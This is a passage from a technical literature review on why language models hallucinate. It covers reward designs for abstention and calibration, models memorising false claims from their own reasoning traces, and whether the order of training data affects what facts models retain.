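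Wu et al. had earlier varied the target and the matching penalty during training, but the model's hallucination rate hardly changed with the target. He et al. trace the failure to the step in GRPO that divides by the standard deviation. If a group contains three abstentions, worth 0 each, and one wrong answer, the wrong answer's advantage is −1.73 whether the penalty is 1 or 9, because the standard deviation also grows ninefold. The size of the penalty likewise has no effect on the advantages in any group with only two different rewards, and most groups in the training run had one or two.

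He and colleagues removed the division. Large penalties could then dominate the updates, so they gradually scaled down the rewards for high targets during training, without changing the best decision at each target. In a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, raising the target from 0.1 to 0.9 increased abstention from about 19% to 49%, averaged over eight benchmarks. Accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target.

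The method worked worst on obscure facts. On SimpleQA Verified, the accuracy of a larger, 30-billion-parameter model fell an average of 37 percentage points short of the target. This implies that only about 9% of the answers it chose to give were right, barely above the 8.3% it got when it had to answer every question. The model gave fewer wrong answers because it abstained more, but it was poor at choosing which questions to skip. On AA-Omniscience, the same calculation gives about 30% when it could abstain and 20% when it couldn't, so it had some ability to choose which of those questions to answer.

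Another approach is to train the model to state its confidence alongside its answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used the reward

c − (q − c)²,

where q is the stated confidence, between 0 and 1, and c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer with full confidence earns 1, and a wrong one with full confidence earns −1. A wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when q = p, where it equals p². The best policy is therefore to give the answer most likely to be right and state its true probability.

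Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions with accompanying passages, some of which lacked the evidence needed to answer. They measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. This error was 0.37 with a right-or-wrong reward and 0.03 with the new reward, while accuracy was almost the same (63.0% and 62.1%). On six other question sets, the base model's error was 0.40, which the right-or-wrong reward raised to 0.46 and the new reward lowered to 0.21.

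This model still answers every question. Kalai and colleagues reserve the word "hallucination" for confident falsehoods, so they would probably not apply it to a wrong birthday given with 10% confidence, but SimpleQA's grader would mark the answer wrong. A developer has to add a cut-off to make the model abstain when its stated confidence is low.

### Learning falsehoods from its own reasoning

Rewards can also affect what a model remembers. Reasoning models write a long trace before answering, where they may suggest an idea, reject it and try another. The usual reward depends only on the final answer, but the update applies to the whole response, including the trace. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, give the example of a trace that places Mount Everest in Arizona, then withdraws the claim and answers correctly. Rewarding that answer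 raises the probability of the whole response, including the false claim.

To test whether models retain such claims, Atmakuru and Goyal trained six open models with GRPO on two sets of questions. They took false statements from traces that led to right answers and turned each into a multiple-choice question whose options were the false statement and three invented alternatives. They then compared how often the model picked its own false statement before and after the update that rewarded it.

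On average, the models picked these statements 4.83 percentage points more often after the update, compared with 0.17 points for false statements from questions not used in training. The probabilities the models assigned to the rewarded statements also rose sharply at the update, which supports the result without relying on multiple choice. Retracting a statement barely helped on the one question set where Atmakuru and Goyal could test this. The increases for retracted and unretracted statements differed by at most 0.18 points in any model.

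The effect was stronger for harder questions, which may be because of how GRPO calculates advantages. In a group of eight responses, a correct one has an advantage of 2.65 if it is the only one, but only 0.38 if seven are correct. A lucky answer to a hard question is therefore reinforced much more strongly, along with any false statements in its trace.

The training also made the models less likely to abstain. When Atmakuru and Goyal replaced one option with "None of the above", the models chose it 7.23 percentage points less often after the update. A second pass through the training questions did not generally erase the false statements. A common penalty for moving too far from the original model did not erase them either, and reduced the effect by only about half a point.

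Choosing a false statement from a list is easier than producing it unprompted, and Atmakuru and Goyal warn that their scores are not hallucination rates. A model might pick Arizona over three other wrong locations for Everest and still give Everest's correct location when a user asks. Accuracy on the test questions rose by about 3 percentage points on one set and 9 on the other over two passes of training. The same training can therefore make a model more accurate overall while strengthening particular falsehoods. The study does not measure whether this training makes the model hallucinate more when it answers users.

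## Does learning fluency before facts cause hallucination?

Language models do learn general patterns before particular facts, but nobody has shown that this sequence makes them hallucinate. The fluency-first hypothesis combines three claims that need separate evidence:

- Models become fluent before they know facts.
- This sequence causes hallucination.
- Another sequence would reduce hallucination.

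The hypothesis seems to circulate mostly in informal discussion, and published explanations tend to point to other causes. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives a related explanation, that the most basic cause is the training objective. Pretraining teaches a model to produce a plausible continuation, and when the model lacks the answer, the most plausible continuation still looks confident. But that would be true whether the model learned fluency or facts first.

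Alansari and Luqman blame hallucination on three features of pretraining, and training order isn't one of them. Models learn superficial cues, such as the presence of the word "not", and they see too few examples of false statements. They are also trained with teacher forcing, which means they always predict the next token from genuine text during training, whereas in use they have to continue their own output, including any mistakes. The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues repeats a list of nine causes that other researchers have proposed, which includes overconfidence, rare training examples and random sampling but not early fluency.

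McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes a study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". This finding helps explain why hallucinations do harm, but it doesn't bear on how often a model hallucinates, because a false birthday counts as one error whether the sentence around it is chatty or terse.

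### Do models become fluent before they know facts?

The most detailed evidence comes from Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?* They trained small models from scratch on biographies of invented people. Each person had a unique name and six details: birth date, birthplace, university, major, employer and current city. A typical sentence was "James Frida Zhu holds a degree in Statistics." The name and the kind of detail always came before the detail itself, so predicting "Statistics" tested whether the model had learned Zhu's major.

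The standard model had 44 million parameters and trained for 16,000 steps with 128 biographies in each, or about 32 biographies for each of the 64,000 people. The researchers wrote 25 sentence templates for each kind of detail and held back five per person for testing, so a model couldn't pass the test by remembering an exact sentence.

They compared the model's loss on these details with a "no knowledge" baseline, which is the loss of a model that has learned which answers are possible and how common each one is, but nothing about any individual. With 100 majors, such a model gives each a probability of 1%, so its loss on the major is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6. A loss below the baseline means the model has learned something about particular people.

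Training went through three phases:

1. In a very short opening phase, the model learned the overall distribution of answers and reached the baseline.
2. Its loss then stayed at the baseline, on a plateau, with almost no correct recall.
3. Finally, it began to link names to details, and its accuracy rose.

In tests with 4,000 to 256,000 people, the length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people. This may be because each person appears half as often when the population doubles, so the model needs longer to learn that a major belongs to a name.

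Zucchet and colleagues ran these experiments with five random seeds, and the results varied little. The same three phases appeared in models with up to 400 million parameters, and in one that used a recurrent design instead of attention. For the rest of the paper they used a single seed per configuration, so the later results are less certain.

#### What happens during the plateau

The model changes internally during the plateau, even though its recall doesn't improve. Attention is the part of a transformer that determines how much each earlier token influences the current prediction. To recall James Frida Zhu's major, the model has to draw on the tokens of his name. If it draws mainly on "holds a degree in", it can predict that a major will follow but not which one.

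Zucchet and colleagues tested the role of attention with an experiment they call attention patching. They trained a reference model and saved snapshots during training. They then trained a new model from the same initial weights, but replaced its attention patterns with those that a snapshot produced on the same text. When the snapshot came from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau. The patterns improved mostly during the plateau, which suggests that this is when the model learns which tokens to attend to.

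Snapshots from steps 500 and 1,000 were an exception, because their attention patterns were worse than those of an untrained model. At that point the model was using the words that signal the kind of detail and paying less attention to names. This is the closest the paper comes to showing that learning general patterns interferes with learning facts, but it shows only a delay, and the model's attention recovered during the plateau. The experiment didn't test whether this early shift in attention makes a finished model hallucinate more.

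#### Models trained on ordinary text

Biographies built from templates are a very narrow kind of language, so "fluency" in these experiments means little more than knowing that a major follows "holds a degree in". In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on ordinary text and code. They tested checkpoints on 91 simple tasks, such as copying a word, turning "run" into "running" and naming a country's capital. For each task, they recorded when a model first passed a fixed accuracy, such as 80%.

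Models learned to copy first, then to make simple changes to words. They generally learned tasks that depend on knowledge, such as translation, later. Multi-step arithmetic and other complex tasks were among the last. The order was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 over 45 pairs, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. Liu and colleagues call this order the "implicit curriculum" because it appeared in models trained on different mixtures of data.

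The agreement depends on using a fixed threshold. It dropped substantially when Liu and colleagues instead recorded when a model reached a set fraction of its own best score. They suggest that a weak model can reach its own low maximum score early without being able to do the task, which is a reasonable explanation. More important limits here are that copying and forming plurals aren't the same as writing fluently, that capitals and currencies are among the most repeated facts in any large body of text, and that the study didn't measure hallucination.

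Models don't learn all their facts in a separate stage after becoming fluent, either. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) labelled every mention of a person, place or other entity that their software could identify in Wikipedia, then trained models with up to 1 billion parameters on the text. During training, the models both learned and forgot frequent facts more than rare ones. Accuracy on questions about entities of varying popularity reached 7.4% overall and 66% when the subject and the answer often appeared together in the training text.

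Models therefore appear to learn general patterns before most particular facts, probably because the patterns occur more often in the training data. The grammar of "was born in" appears in thousands of documents, but a given person's birthplace may appear in only one. Even with randomly shuffled data, a model would tend to learn common patterns first.

### When do false answers begin?

If early fluency caused hallucination, we might expect confident falsehoods to appear during that early phase. Zucchet and colleagues tested this by asking their model to complete biographies of 16,000 people who weren't in the training data. The model can't know anything about these people, so its loss can at best match the baseline. A loss above the baseline means the model gives too much probability to wrong answers.

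During the plateau, the model's loss on these unseen people matched the baseline. It rose above the baseline shortly afterward, as the model began to recall facts about the people it had been trained on. So the model became overconfident as it learned these facts, after it had already learned the general patterns.

The plateau model still wasn't necessarily truthful. In the table, a user asks for the major of someone who isn't in the training data. The plateau figures follow from the 100 equally common majors. The 60% in the second row is invented to illustrate a model that has become overconfident and spreads its remaining probability evenly over the other majors.

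| Stage | Highest probability for any major | Average loss | Sampled answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | 1% | 4.6 | 99% |
| After learning about other people | 60% | 5.5 | 99% |

Both models are wrong equally often because neither has any information about this person. The loss is higher in the second row because that model usually gives the right major a probability of only about 0.4%, which the loss penalises heavily.

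When hallucination begins therefore depends on how it is defined. Zucchet and colleagues count overconfident predictions about people the model hasn't seen, and by that definition hallucination begins when the model starts to learn individual facts. If hallucination means any plausible false statement presented as fact, the plateau model hallucinates about nearly everyone, including the people in its training data. Its sampled answers would be wrong about 99.7% of the time, averaged over the six kinds of detail. A reader can't tell from the sentence "She holds a degree in Statistics" whether the model gave "Statistics" a probability of 1% or 60%.

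The distinction matters if a developer makes the model abstain whenever its top answer has a probability below 50%. The plateau model would abstain on every question about majors, while the model in the second row would answer and almost always be wrong. The real model was less confident about unseen people than about people it had trained on, so a well-chosen cut-off could still catch some of its errors.

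Learning true facts makes a model overconfident about people it hasn't seen in training, plausibly because it learns to associate each name with specific details and then does the same with a new name. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that storing facts about more people might make this worse, because the internal representations of names would lie closer together and a new name would be harder to distinguish from a stored one. They leave this for future work and describe their whole analysis of hallucination as preliminary.

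#### Timing in larger models

Experiments on ordinary text give less clear evidence. *From Loops to Oops* (2024) examines what models fall back on when they are uncertain. After 2 to 4 billion tokens of training, the open model Pythia-6.9B mainly repeated facts it had already given. As training continued, it repeated itself less and hallucinated more. The 12-billion-parameter Pythia and the OLMo models followed similar trends. This broadly agrees with the biography experiments, since the models invented more as they became more capable. However, some of the increase may have come from models inventing facts where they would earlier have repeated them.

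*Hallucination Detox* (2024) reports no clear point in training at which hallucination starts. It follows Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters through 20 evenly spaced checkpoints, and the hallucination measures rise and fall throughout. On question answering, the models' answers match the correct ones best at earlier checkpoints. One measure, SelfCheckGPT, checks whether a model's answers agree with one another, so some of the movement could reflect changes in consistency rather than truth.

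#### Does the timing show a cause?

The timing counts against the simple version of the hypothesis, in which fluency alone produces confident falsehoods, but it doesn't rule out an indirect effect. The attention patterns that form during the plateau allow a model to recall facts about familiar people, and may also lead it to invent facts about unfamiliar people.

To test whether learning order causes hallucination, researchers would have to train a model that learns facts and general patterns in a different order and compare the results. The biography experiments can't test this because every model went through the same three phases. Similarly, if nearly all models follow the implicit curriculum and learn skills in much the same order, that order can't explain much of the difference between a model that hallucinates often and one that rarely does, though it might still be a background condition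 for hallucination in all of them.

### Does a different sequence reduce hallucination?

A language model can't learn facts without learning some language, because the facts come in sentences. It is more realistic to vary which facts the model sees early. In their discussion, Zucchet and colleagues argue that a model doesn't retain data it saw before the end of the plateau. They therefore suggest starting pretraining with synthetic data and saving real facts until the model can store them. If they are right, putting the facts first would be counterproductive.

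#### The warm-up schedule

Zucchet and colleagues found a training schedule that helped a model learn more facts. They trained the model first on a small group of people and then on everyone. Each person in the small group came up often, so the plateau was short. Once the model had learned where to look, it could apply that to the other people.

With 128,000 people and 16,000 training steps, the model trained this way recalled 94.92% of the details correctly. To test whether leaving some people out would work as well, the researchers trained a model on only 83,000 people. It recalled 97.72% of their details, or only 63.26% of the details for all 128,000. The researchers also report that the schedule beat uniform sampling and the best fixed distribution in which some people appeared more often than others.

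The schedule changes how often each person appears in training as well as when, so it doesn't isolate the effect of training order. At the largest setting tested for 128,000 people, the warm-up used 32,000 of them and took half of the training. Those 32,000 people would each appear about 40 times and everyone else about 8 times, compared with 16 times each under uniform sampling. Since the schedule also beat the fixed uneven distributions, timing probably contributed to the gain. But no comparison matched the number of appearances person by person, and these runs used one seed.

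Zucchet and colleagues report the schedule's effect on hallucination only in Appendix F, where they write that "progressively increasing the population size did not significantly affect these metrics" but give no figures. Their main text and Appendix E report its effect on knowledge, and Appendix E compares many versions of the schedule by loss and accuracy on people in the training data.

That sentence could describe a single run in which the population grew, as in the warm-up schedule, or several runs, each with a larger population than the last. The first reading seems more likely, because the sentence is an example of a change in the input distribution and the next paragraph lists the effect of a larger population as a question for future work. If so, in the closest thing to a direct test, changing the schedule made little difference to overconfidence about unseen people, but the paper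 reports this in only one sentence, without data.

The schedule could still lower a measured hallucination rate. If a test covers only people in the training data and the model always answers, each additional correct answer means one fewer false one. The rate would fall because the model had learned more facts, but its answers about people outside the training data could be as bad as before. A test split evenly between people in the training data and people outside it would show a smaller improvement.

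#### Adding new people later

Zucchet and colleagues also took a model that had learned about 64,000 people and fine-tuned it on biographies of new ones. Within a few hundred steps, the model forgot much of what it had learned about the original people and learned very little about the new ones. It forgot more when the biographies covered more new people. With longer fine-tuning, it started to learn about the new people.

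Overconfidence seems to be part of the problem. The model starts with confident, wrong predictions about the new people, and the many updates needed to correct them also damage what it has stored about others. Its attention patterns barely changed during fine-tuning, and a much simpler network without attention showed the same kind of forgetting. Zucchet and colleagues conclude that the damage is mainly in the feed-forward layers, the parts of a transformer that store links between names and facts.

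Replay, mixing some of the original biographies into the fine-tuning data, helped the model recover what it had lost and reduced the final damage, but it didn't prevent the initial drop. Fine-tuning on people the model had already seen, but only rarely, worked much better. It raised accuracy on this group from about 50% to nearly 70%, without the rapid forgetting that fine-tuning on new people caused.

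These results show that late additions can erase earlier facts, but they provide little evidence about the effect of learning fluency first. The model had learned both the language of the biographies and thousands of facts before fine-tuning began. The researchers measured how much it forgot but not how often it hallucinated about the forgotten facts.

#### One group after another

Another experiment comes closer to changing order alone. Zucchet and colleagues divided 64,000 people into groups and trained a model on one group at a time. If each group gets an equal share of the training steps, every person appears about as often as in a shuffled run, so only the timing differs.

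The model learned new groups more easily as training went on, probably because its attention patterns had improved. But it forgot earlier groups much faster than it learned new ones. With eight groups, the finished model recalled more about the seventh than about the eighth, because the learning-rate schedule had made the updates so small by the eighth group that the model learned little about it and forgot little about the seventh.

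Training order therefore had a large effect on which facts the model retained, and most of that effect was harmful. If such a model has to answer every question, it will give false answers about people whose details it has forgotten. This arrangement is extreme, though, because no group reappears later in training, whereas ordinary pretraining data mentions many of the same people and places throughout.

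### What the singleton bound means for order

The lower bound that Kalai and colleagues proved for arbitrary facts applies to any training order. It holds for "any algorithm which takes N training samples" and produces a model, and putting easy documents first or holding back encyclopedia articles until the end is part of the algorithm. The proof doesn't depend on next-token prediction or transformers, so it would also cover a system that somehow stored all its facts before learning to write.

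Reordering the training examples doesn't change the singleton rate, because the rate depends only on counts. With 100 million examples and a singleton rate of 20%, the lower bound on a base model's error rate is 18% minus δ, the measure of poor calibration. A well-calibrated model has a δ close to zero, so no training order can bring its error rate far below 18%.

This weakens the claim that learning fluency first causes hallucination. A calibrated model that learned facts before fluency would still have to make these errors, because the birthdays would still be missing from its training data.

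Training order could still affect the error rate within this bound. Suppose a shuffled training run produces a model with an error rate of 30% and a δ of 1%, so that the lower bound is 17%. A better order might help the model retain more of the facts it has seen, which could remove up to 13 percentage points of error without changing δ. Real models often make errors of this kind, as Hron and colleagues found when they tested their models on facts from the training data.

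The new order could get the error rate below 17% only by making the model less calibrated. If δ rose to 8%, the bound would fall to 10%. The error rate wouldn't necessarily fall with it, because a badly calibrated model can also be wrong all the time. An order that made a base model abstain far more often than its training text does could lower the error rate. In the extreme case, a model that always responds "I don't know" makes no errors, but its δ would be 0.9 if 90% of the training examples gave an answer.

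In their repetition experiments, Miao and Kearns showed that calibration can change the hallucination rate while the singleton rate stays fixed. The hallucination rate fell significantly in six of eight configurations. A lower rate may therefore mean either that the model retained more facts or that it became overconfident about a few facts and started to repeat them more often. Because the experiments changed the amount of repetition, they aren't evidence that reordering alone would have the same effect.

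## Does the order of data within pretraining matter?

The order of pretraining data can change how quickly a small model improves, and it probably affects which facts a model retains at the end of training. Nobody has shown that data order changes how often a model hallucinates, because researchers who vary the order almost always measure something else.

### How to build a curriculum

A curriculum needs a difficulty score for each document, a sort direction, and a pacing rule that sets how fast training moves along the difficulty scale.

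Difficulty scores usually come from simple properties of the text. Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Random Sampling*, considered 15 and kept six that overlapped little: number of tokens, Flesch Reading Ease (a readability formula), vocabulary variety, average tokens per word, how much software can compress the text, and perplexity, which is high when an existing language model predicts the text badly. None of the six measures how many facts a document contains or whether they are true. A one-line entry giving someone's birthday may score as easy and a novel as hard, so an easy-to-hard curriculum doesn't necessarily teach fluency before facts.

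Curricula usually run from easy to hard, but the direction isn't always clear. Zhang and colleagues describe sorting texts by Flesch score in ascending order. Because a higher score means easier text, this would put the hardest text first unless they reversed the scale. Models trained in the Flesch order did start more slowly than those trained on shuffled data, then caught up.

With strict sorting, the model goes through the documents in order of score. The alternative is to divide them into N groups of equal size and sample from each group in turn. If training uses T tokens, linear pacing takes T/N from each group. Quadratic pacing takes more from the harder groups, so the ith easiest group supplies roughly

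T × i² / (1² + 2² + … + N²)

tokens. With ten groups, the easiest supplies less than 1% of the tokens and the hardest about a quarter. Inverse quadratic pacing does the opposite, and an interleaved curriculum repeats the whole easy-to-hard sweep several times.

Quadratic pacing therefore changes which text the model trains on as well as the order. If it beats random sampling, the cause may be the larger share of hard text rather than the order. Strict sorting tests order more cleanly because the sorted and shuffled runs can use the same documents.

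### What the curriculum studies found

Three other studies compared data orders in different settings. Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, trained their models for much longer. Dini, Domenichelli and colleagues (2026), in *On the impact of pretraining data ordering*, used Italian text. Schoenegger, Thoma and colleagues (2025), in *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data*, trained on only about as much text as a hundred long novels contain.

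| Study | Model sizes | Training data | Orders compared | Repeat runs | What they measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Mainly 0.5 billion parameters, some 1 and 3 billion | 10 to 100 billion tokens of English web text | Random; six scores with several pacing rules | Three runs each for the baseline and six curricula | Eight general benchmarks |
| Elgaar and Amiri | 14 million to 1 billion | 300 billion tokens of mixed text and code | Random; three linguistic scores; one reversed | Three seeds for the two smallest sizes | Loss, training stability, grammar, general benchmarks |
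| Dini and colleagues | 65 million | 240 million tokens of Italian Wikipedia, three passes | Five random orders; three scores; all of these reversed | Three seeds | Loss, linguistic features, three language tasks |
| Schoenegger and colleagues | 97 and 126 million | 10 million words, usually ten passes | Random; three conventional curricula; ten based on influence | None | Loss, general benchmarks |

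None of the four measured hallucination or tested whether the models could recall particular facts.

#### Sorting by text difficulty

In the main experiments by Zhang and colleagues, strict sorting helped most in the first 4 billion of 10 billion tokens, and the advantage then shrank. Sorting by vocabulary variety worked best. It raised the highest average score by 1.8% and needed 17.9% fewer training steps.

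The gains were larger when sorted data came first and another 10 billion shuffled tokens followed. The paper's headline improvement of 3.5% comes from a model that started the shuffled data from its best checkpoint and so skipped the last part of the sorted data. A model that finished the sorted data gained 2.6%. The 2.6% figure is the better estimate of the effect of order, because that model and the baseline trained on the same documents. A 3-billion-parameter model that also finished its sorted data gained 2.0%.

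Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the gains came from skipping hard text. For three curricula that peaked early, they shuffled only the data used before the peak and trained a new model on it. This model beat the ordinary shuffled baseline, so leaving out the hardest text did help. But the model trained on the same data in its original order did better still.

That is good evidence that order can affect general performance. The comparison slightly favours the ordered runs, though, because the researchers set the cut-off where those runs scored highest. They also repeated only one of the three curricula.

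The benchmarks are a weak test of factual knowledge. Zhang and colleagues class only one of the eight, a set of multiple-choice science questions called ARC-Challenge, as a test of world knowledge. When they trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens to compare two kinds of hardware, it scored 19% on ARC-Challenge, below the 25% or so expected from guessing among four options. An improvement in the average score at this size is therefore more likely to come from the other tests.

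#### A longer run with a reversed control

Elgaar and Amiri split The Pile, a public text collection, into fixed blocks of 2,048 tokens and changed only the order of the blocks. One curriculum sorted the blocks by the average age at which people learn their words, another by how common their words are in everyday English, and a third by verb variation, which is the number of different verbs divided by the square root of the total number of verbs.

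The smallest models went through the same sequence of training phases with all four data orders, including the random one, but the length of each phase differed between orders. The researchers identified these phases from statistics of the weights, so the phases do not describe what the models knew.

Late in training, small models trained on shuffled data became less stable and their loss got worse. The curricula reduced this problem in models with up to 160 million parameters. The differences had mostly disappeared at 410 million parameters, with no sign of them returning at 1 billion.

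The effects on grammar varied by curriculum, and a curriculum can improve one part of a model's fluency while damaging another. Sorting by verb variation raised accuracy on one type of question construction by about 9 percentage points on average, but slightly lowered it in the 410-million-parameter model. Sorting by word frequency lowered accuracy on phrases such as "at most" by about 14 points on average.

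To test whether direction mattered, Elgaar and Amiri reversed the verb-variation order for a model with 31 million parameters. Its average score on eight benchmarks was lower than with the original order through most of training, and the late advantage over shuffled data disappeared. This is a useful control because reversing the order keeps the same blocks and the same grouping of similar blocks, but it covers only one score and one small model.

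Their most important caution is that sorting by difficulty also sorts by source. The frequency curriculum put more code from GitHub near the start, more medical abstracts in the middle and more web pages towards the end. Its early blocks were easy for models to predict, but they contained many words that are rare in everyday English. An effect could therefore come from difficulty, source or both. Sorting within each source would help distinguish them. The problem is especially serious for factual recall, since moving the medical abstracts also moves many of the medical facts.

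#### Differences between random orders

Dini and colleagues provide the best evidence on how much results vary by chance. They sorted individual sentences by length and by two measures of readability, and trained both decoder models, which predict the next token like the models behind chatbots, and encoder models, which fill in missing words using the text on both sides.

On the three language tasks, final scores usually differed by about 0.01 between curricula and random orders, less than the variation between seeds. In sentiment analysis, for example, the decoder's average score ranged from 0.709 to 0.730 across ten random orders and from 0.719 to 0.742 across the six curricula. The curriculum with the highest score put the hardest sentences first.

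Order did change how the models developed. Some features of Italian seemed to emerge earlier in models trained on the longest sentences first, but these models had also seen more text. After the same number of steps, a longest-first decoder had seen about 56 million tokens and a shortest-first one 6.5 million. The lead disappeared when Dini and colleagues compared models that had seen the same number of tokens. By the end of training, the clearest gains were in features related to the sorting rule, such as word length when the data was sorted by a readability formula that uses it.

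#### Sorting by influence

Schoenegger and colleagues replaced human ideas of difficulty with a score based on how each document affects training. They first trained a model on shuffled data, then compared the weight update each document would cause with the average update from the rest of the data. A typical document scores high because it pushes the weights in much the same direction as the others, while an unusual one scores low.

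The largest gain was 12.42 percentage points, for the encoder model RoBERTa. But that curriculum discarded the least influential half of the documents in each pass and shuffled the rest, so the gain reflects the choice of documents more than their order. The largest gain for a Llama model, a decoder, was 4.62 points and did come from sorting. However, the Llama model trained on the same data in random order ended with a higher evaluation loss than it had near the start, which suggests that its training went wrong and that part of the gain may reflect a poor baseline.

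Neither sorting direction was consistently better. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that sorting in either direction may help by putting similar documents in the same batch. *What Makes a Good Curriculum?* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also found that no direction was always best in post-training on mathematics.

### What happens to a fact after the model sees it

Average benchmark scores can hide large changes in a model's recall of particular facts. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, tracked individual facts step by step. They resumed pretraining OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and inserted passages about invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars. They inserted some passages once and others ten times, 100 steps apart, with the repeats either copied exactly or paraphrased.

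After each exposure, the probability of the correct words rose within a few steps and then fell as training continued on other text. Chang and colleagues measured how much of the gain in log probability remained. If R is the remaining fraction, its change between steps t₁ and t₂ after the peak is approximately

ΔR = −a × log(t₂/t₁),

where a larger a means faster forgetting. Every tenfold increase in the number of steps therefore costs the same share of the original gain. Suppose that share is 25%. The model keeps 75% of the gain after 10 steps, 50% after 100 and 25% after 1,000, and has lost all of it after 10,000.

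A model can build up knowledge of a fact over many exposures only if the fact reappears before the model has forgotten it. Chang and colleagues call the longest interval between exposures that still allows learning the "learnability threshold". They hypothesize that models struggle with rare facts because those facts reappear at intervals longer than this threshold, and note that the true threshold probably varies between facts.

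If they are right, order matters most for facts that appear a moderate number of times. In the example above, ten mentions spread evenly over 100,000 steps would be 10,000 steps apart, so their effects would not build up. If all ten came in the last 1,000 steps, the model would probably remember the fact at the end of training, but it would probably forget the fact if they came in the first 1,000. A shuffle leaves their timing partly to chance, while a curriculum that groups documents by subject could put most mentions of a fact close together.

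Chang and colleagues did not test the effect of order by moving the same facts to different points in a complete training run. They also measured the probabilities the model assigned rather than the answers it gave. The probability of a correct birthday can rise from 0.1% to 1%, and the model will still answer wrong almost every time.

Repeating a fact in the same words produced larger immediate gains than paraphrasing it, but the models generally forgot it faster, and the difference in gains had largely disappeared by the end of the test. Smaller batches also led to faster forgetting.

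#### Do models learn new facts less readily late in training?

Chang and colleagues inserted the facts at three points, after the 7-billion-parameter model had trained on about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. Each exposure produced about the same immediate gain at all three points. A 1-billion-parameter model behaved much less steadily at the earliest point, which fits Zucchet and colleagues' finding that a model needs some training before it can store facts.

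Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, got a less encouraging result with OLMo models of the same two sizes. (This is not the Kim who audited definitions of hallucination.) They took checkpoints from different points in pretraining and trained each one further on biomedical abstracts, with invented facts inserted ten times. Later checkpoints learned less about the new facts, and their scores on six general benchmarks fell more.

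Kim and colleagues link this to the feed-forward layers, where a model stores much of its factual knowledge. Each layer combines many stored vectors, and the input determines how strongly it uses each one. If pᵢ is vector i's average share of the activity in a layer, that layer's "knowledge entropy" is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, and the model's total is the sum over its layers. The total fell throughout pretraining, which means the models relied on a narrower set of vectors. New facts may then overwrite old ones more often. When the researchers artificially made inactive vectors more active, the final model learned more and forgot less, but it did not do as well as an earlier checkpoint with the same entropy.

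Chang's team measured the gain just after each exposure, while Kim's team measured what remained at the end of further training. That difference cannot fully explain their differing results, because Chang's team did not find faster forgetting at later checkpoints either. The change of subject in Kim's experiments probably matters, as does batch size. Kim's team used batches of 128 sequences in their main experiments, compared with 2,048 in ordinary OLMo pretraining. Chang's result is the better guide to order within pretraining because the team continued training on the original mixture of text. Kim's result is more relevant to a developer who adds a new subject after pretraining.

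Facts placed late in pretraining may therefore be harder to store in some settings, but the model has less time to forget them. The size of the updates at each point in training partly determines which effect is larger. Neither study compared the hallucination rates of the resulting models.

#### Does the order leave a trace?

Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, found that a model's activations can reveal roughly when it learned a fact. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on six sets of questions and answers, one after another. The questions were about famous people, with made-up names in place of the real ones so that the model could not use what it had learned in pretraining.

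The researchers then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to tell names in the earliest set from names in the latest. It was right more than 90% of the time on names it had not trained on, where guessing would give 50%. After the model had trained for 30 more passes through all six sets mixed together, accuracy was still about 63%. Probes performed at chance when the model had seen the sets mixed together from the start, so the activations in the first model still reflected the original order.

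The trace depends on how long the model trained on a set as well as how recently. Training on an old set again moved it to the "recent" end of the scale, and so did training on a set for longer. Names the model had never seen lay at the opposite end. A model might therefore treat facts from early in training as less familiar and abstain on them more often, or it might guess more readily about recent names. Krasheninnikov and colleagues did not test either idea, and they worked with fine-tuning, where each set formed a separate block, unlike in shuffled pretraining.

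### Which studies report a hallucination rate?

Some researchers have measured hallucination during or after pretraining, but they did not compare different orders of the same data. *The Dawn After the Dark* (2024) reports the hallucination rate at successive pretraining checkpoints. The rate fluctuated, but overall it fell in biomedicine, science and general questions and worsened in finance and education. It was higher for entities that rarely appear in the training text, as expected from the work on forgetting.

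*Hallucination Detox* studied Pythia models that all saw their training data in the same order, so its results can't show the effect of changing that order. The paper reports that a model's training loss can level off without its hallucinations becoming less frequent. A curriculum that reaches a given loss sooner may therefore not change the hallucination rate. Hron and colleagues measured the rate directly in models trained from scratch, but did not vary the data order.

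The closest exceptions are the repetition experiments by Miao and Kearns and the warm-up schedule of Zucchet and colleagues, but both changed how often examples appeared as well as when.

General benchmarks can't fill this gap. Most benchmarks in the curriculum studies require a model to choose from a set of answers and give no credit for abstaining. A curriculum could raise a model's score by improving its grammar or common sense, but the model could still invent a birthday whenever a user asks for one it hasn't learned.

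## Does it matter whether facts are taught before or after skills?

Both orders have helped in experiments, but on different measures. Teaching a model facts before the task has reduced false claims, while teaching it to answer questions first has helped it learn more from new documents. Most of these methods also change the data or which weights are trained, so order is rarely the only possible cause of the improvement.

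Training order is easier to study in fine-tuning than in pretraining, because the runs are short and researchers can check beforehand which facts the model knows.

### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

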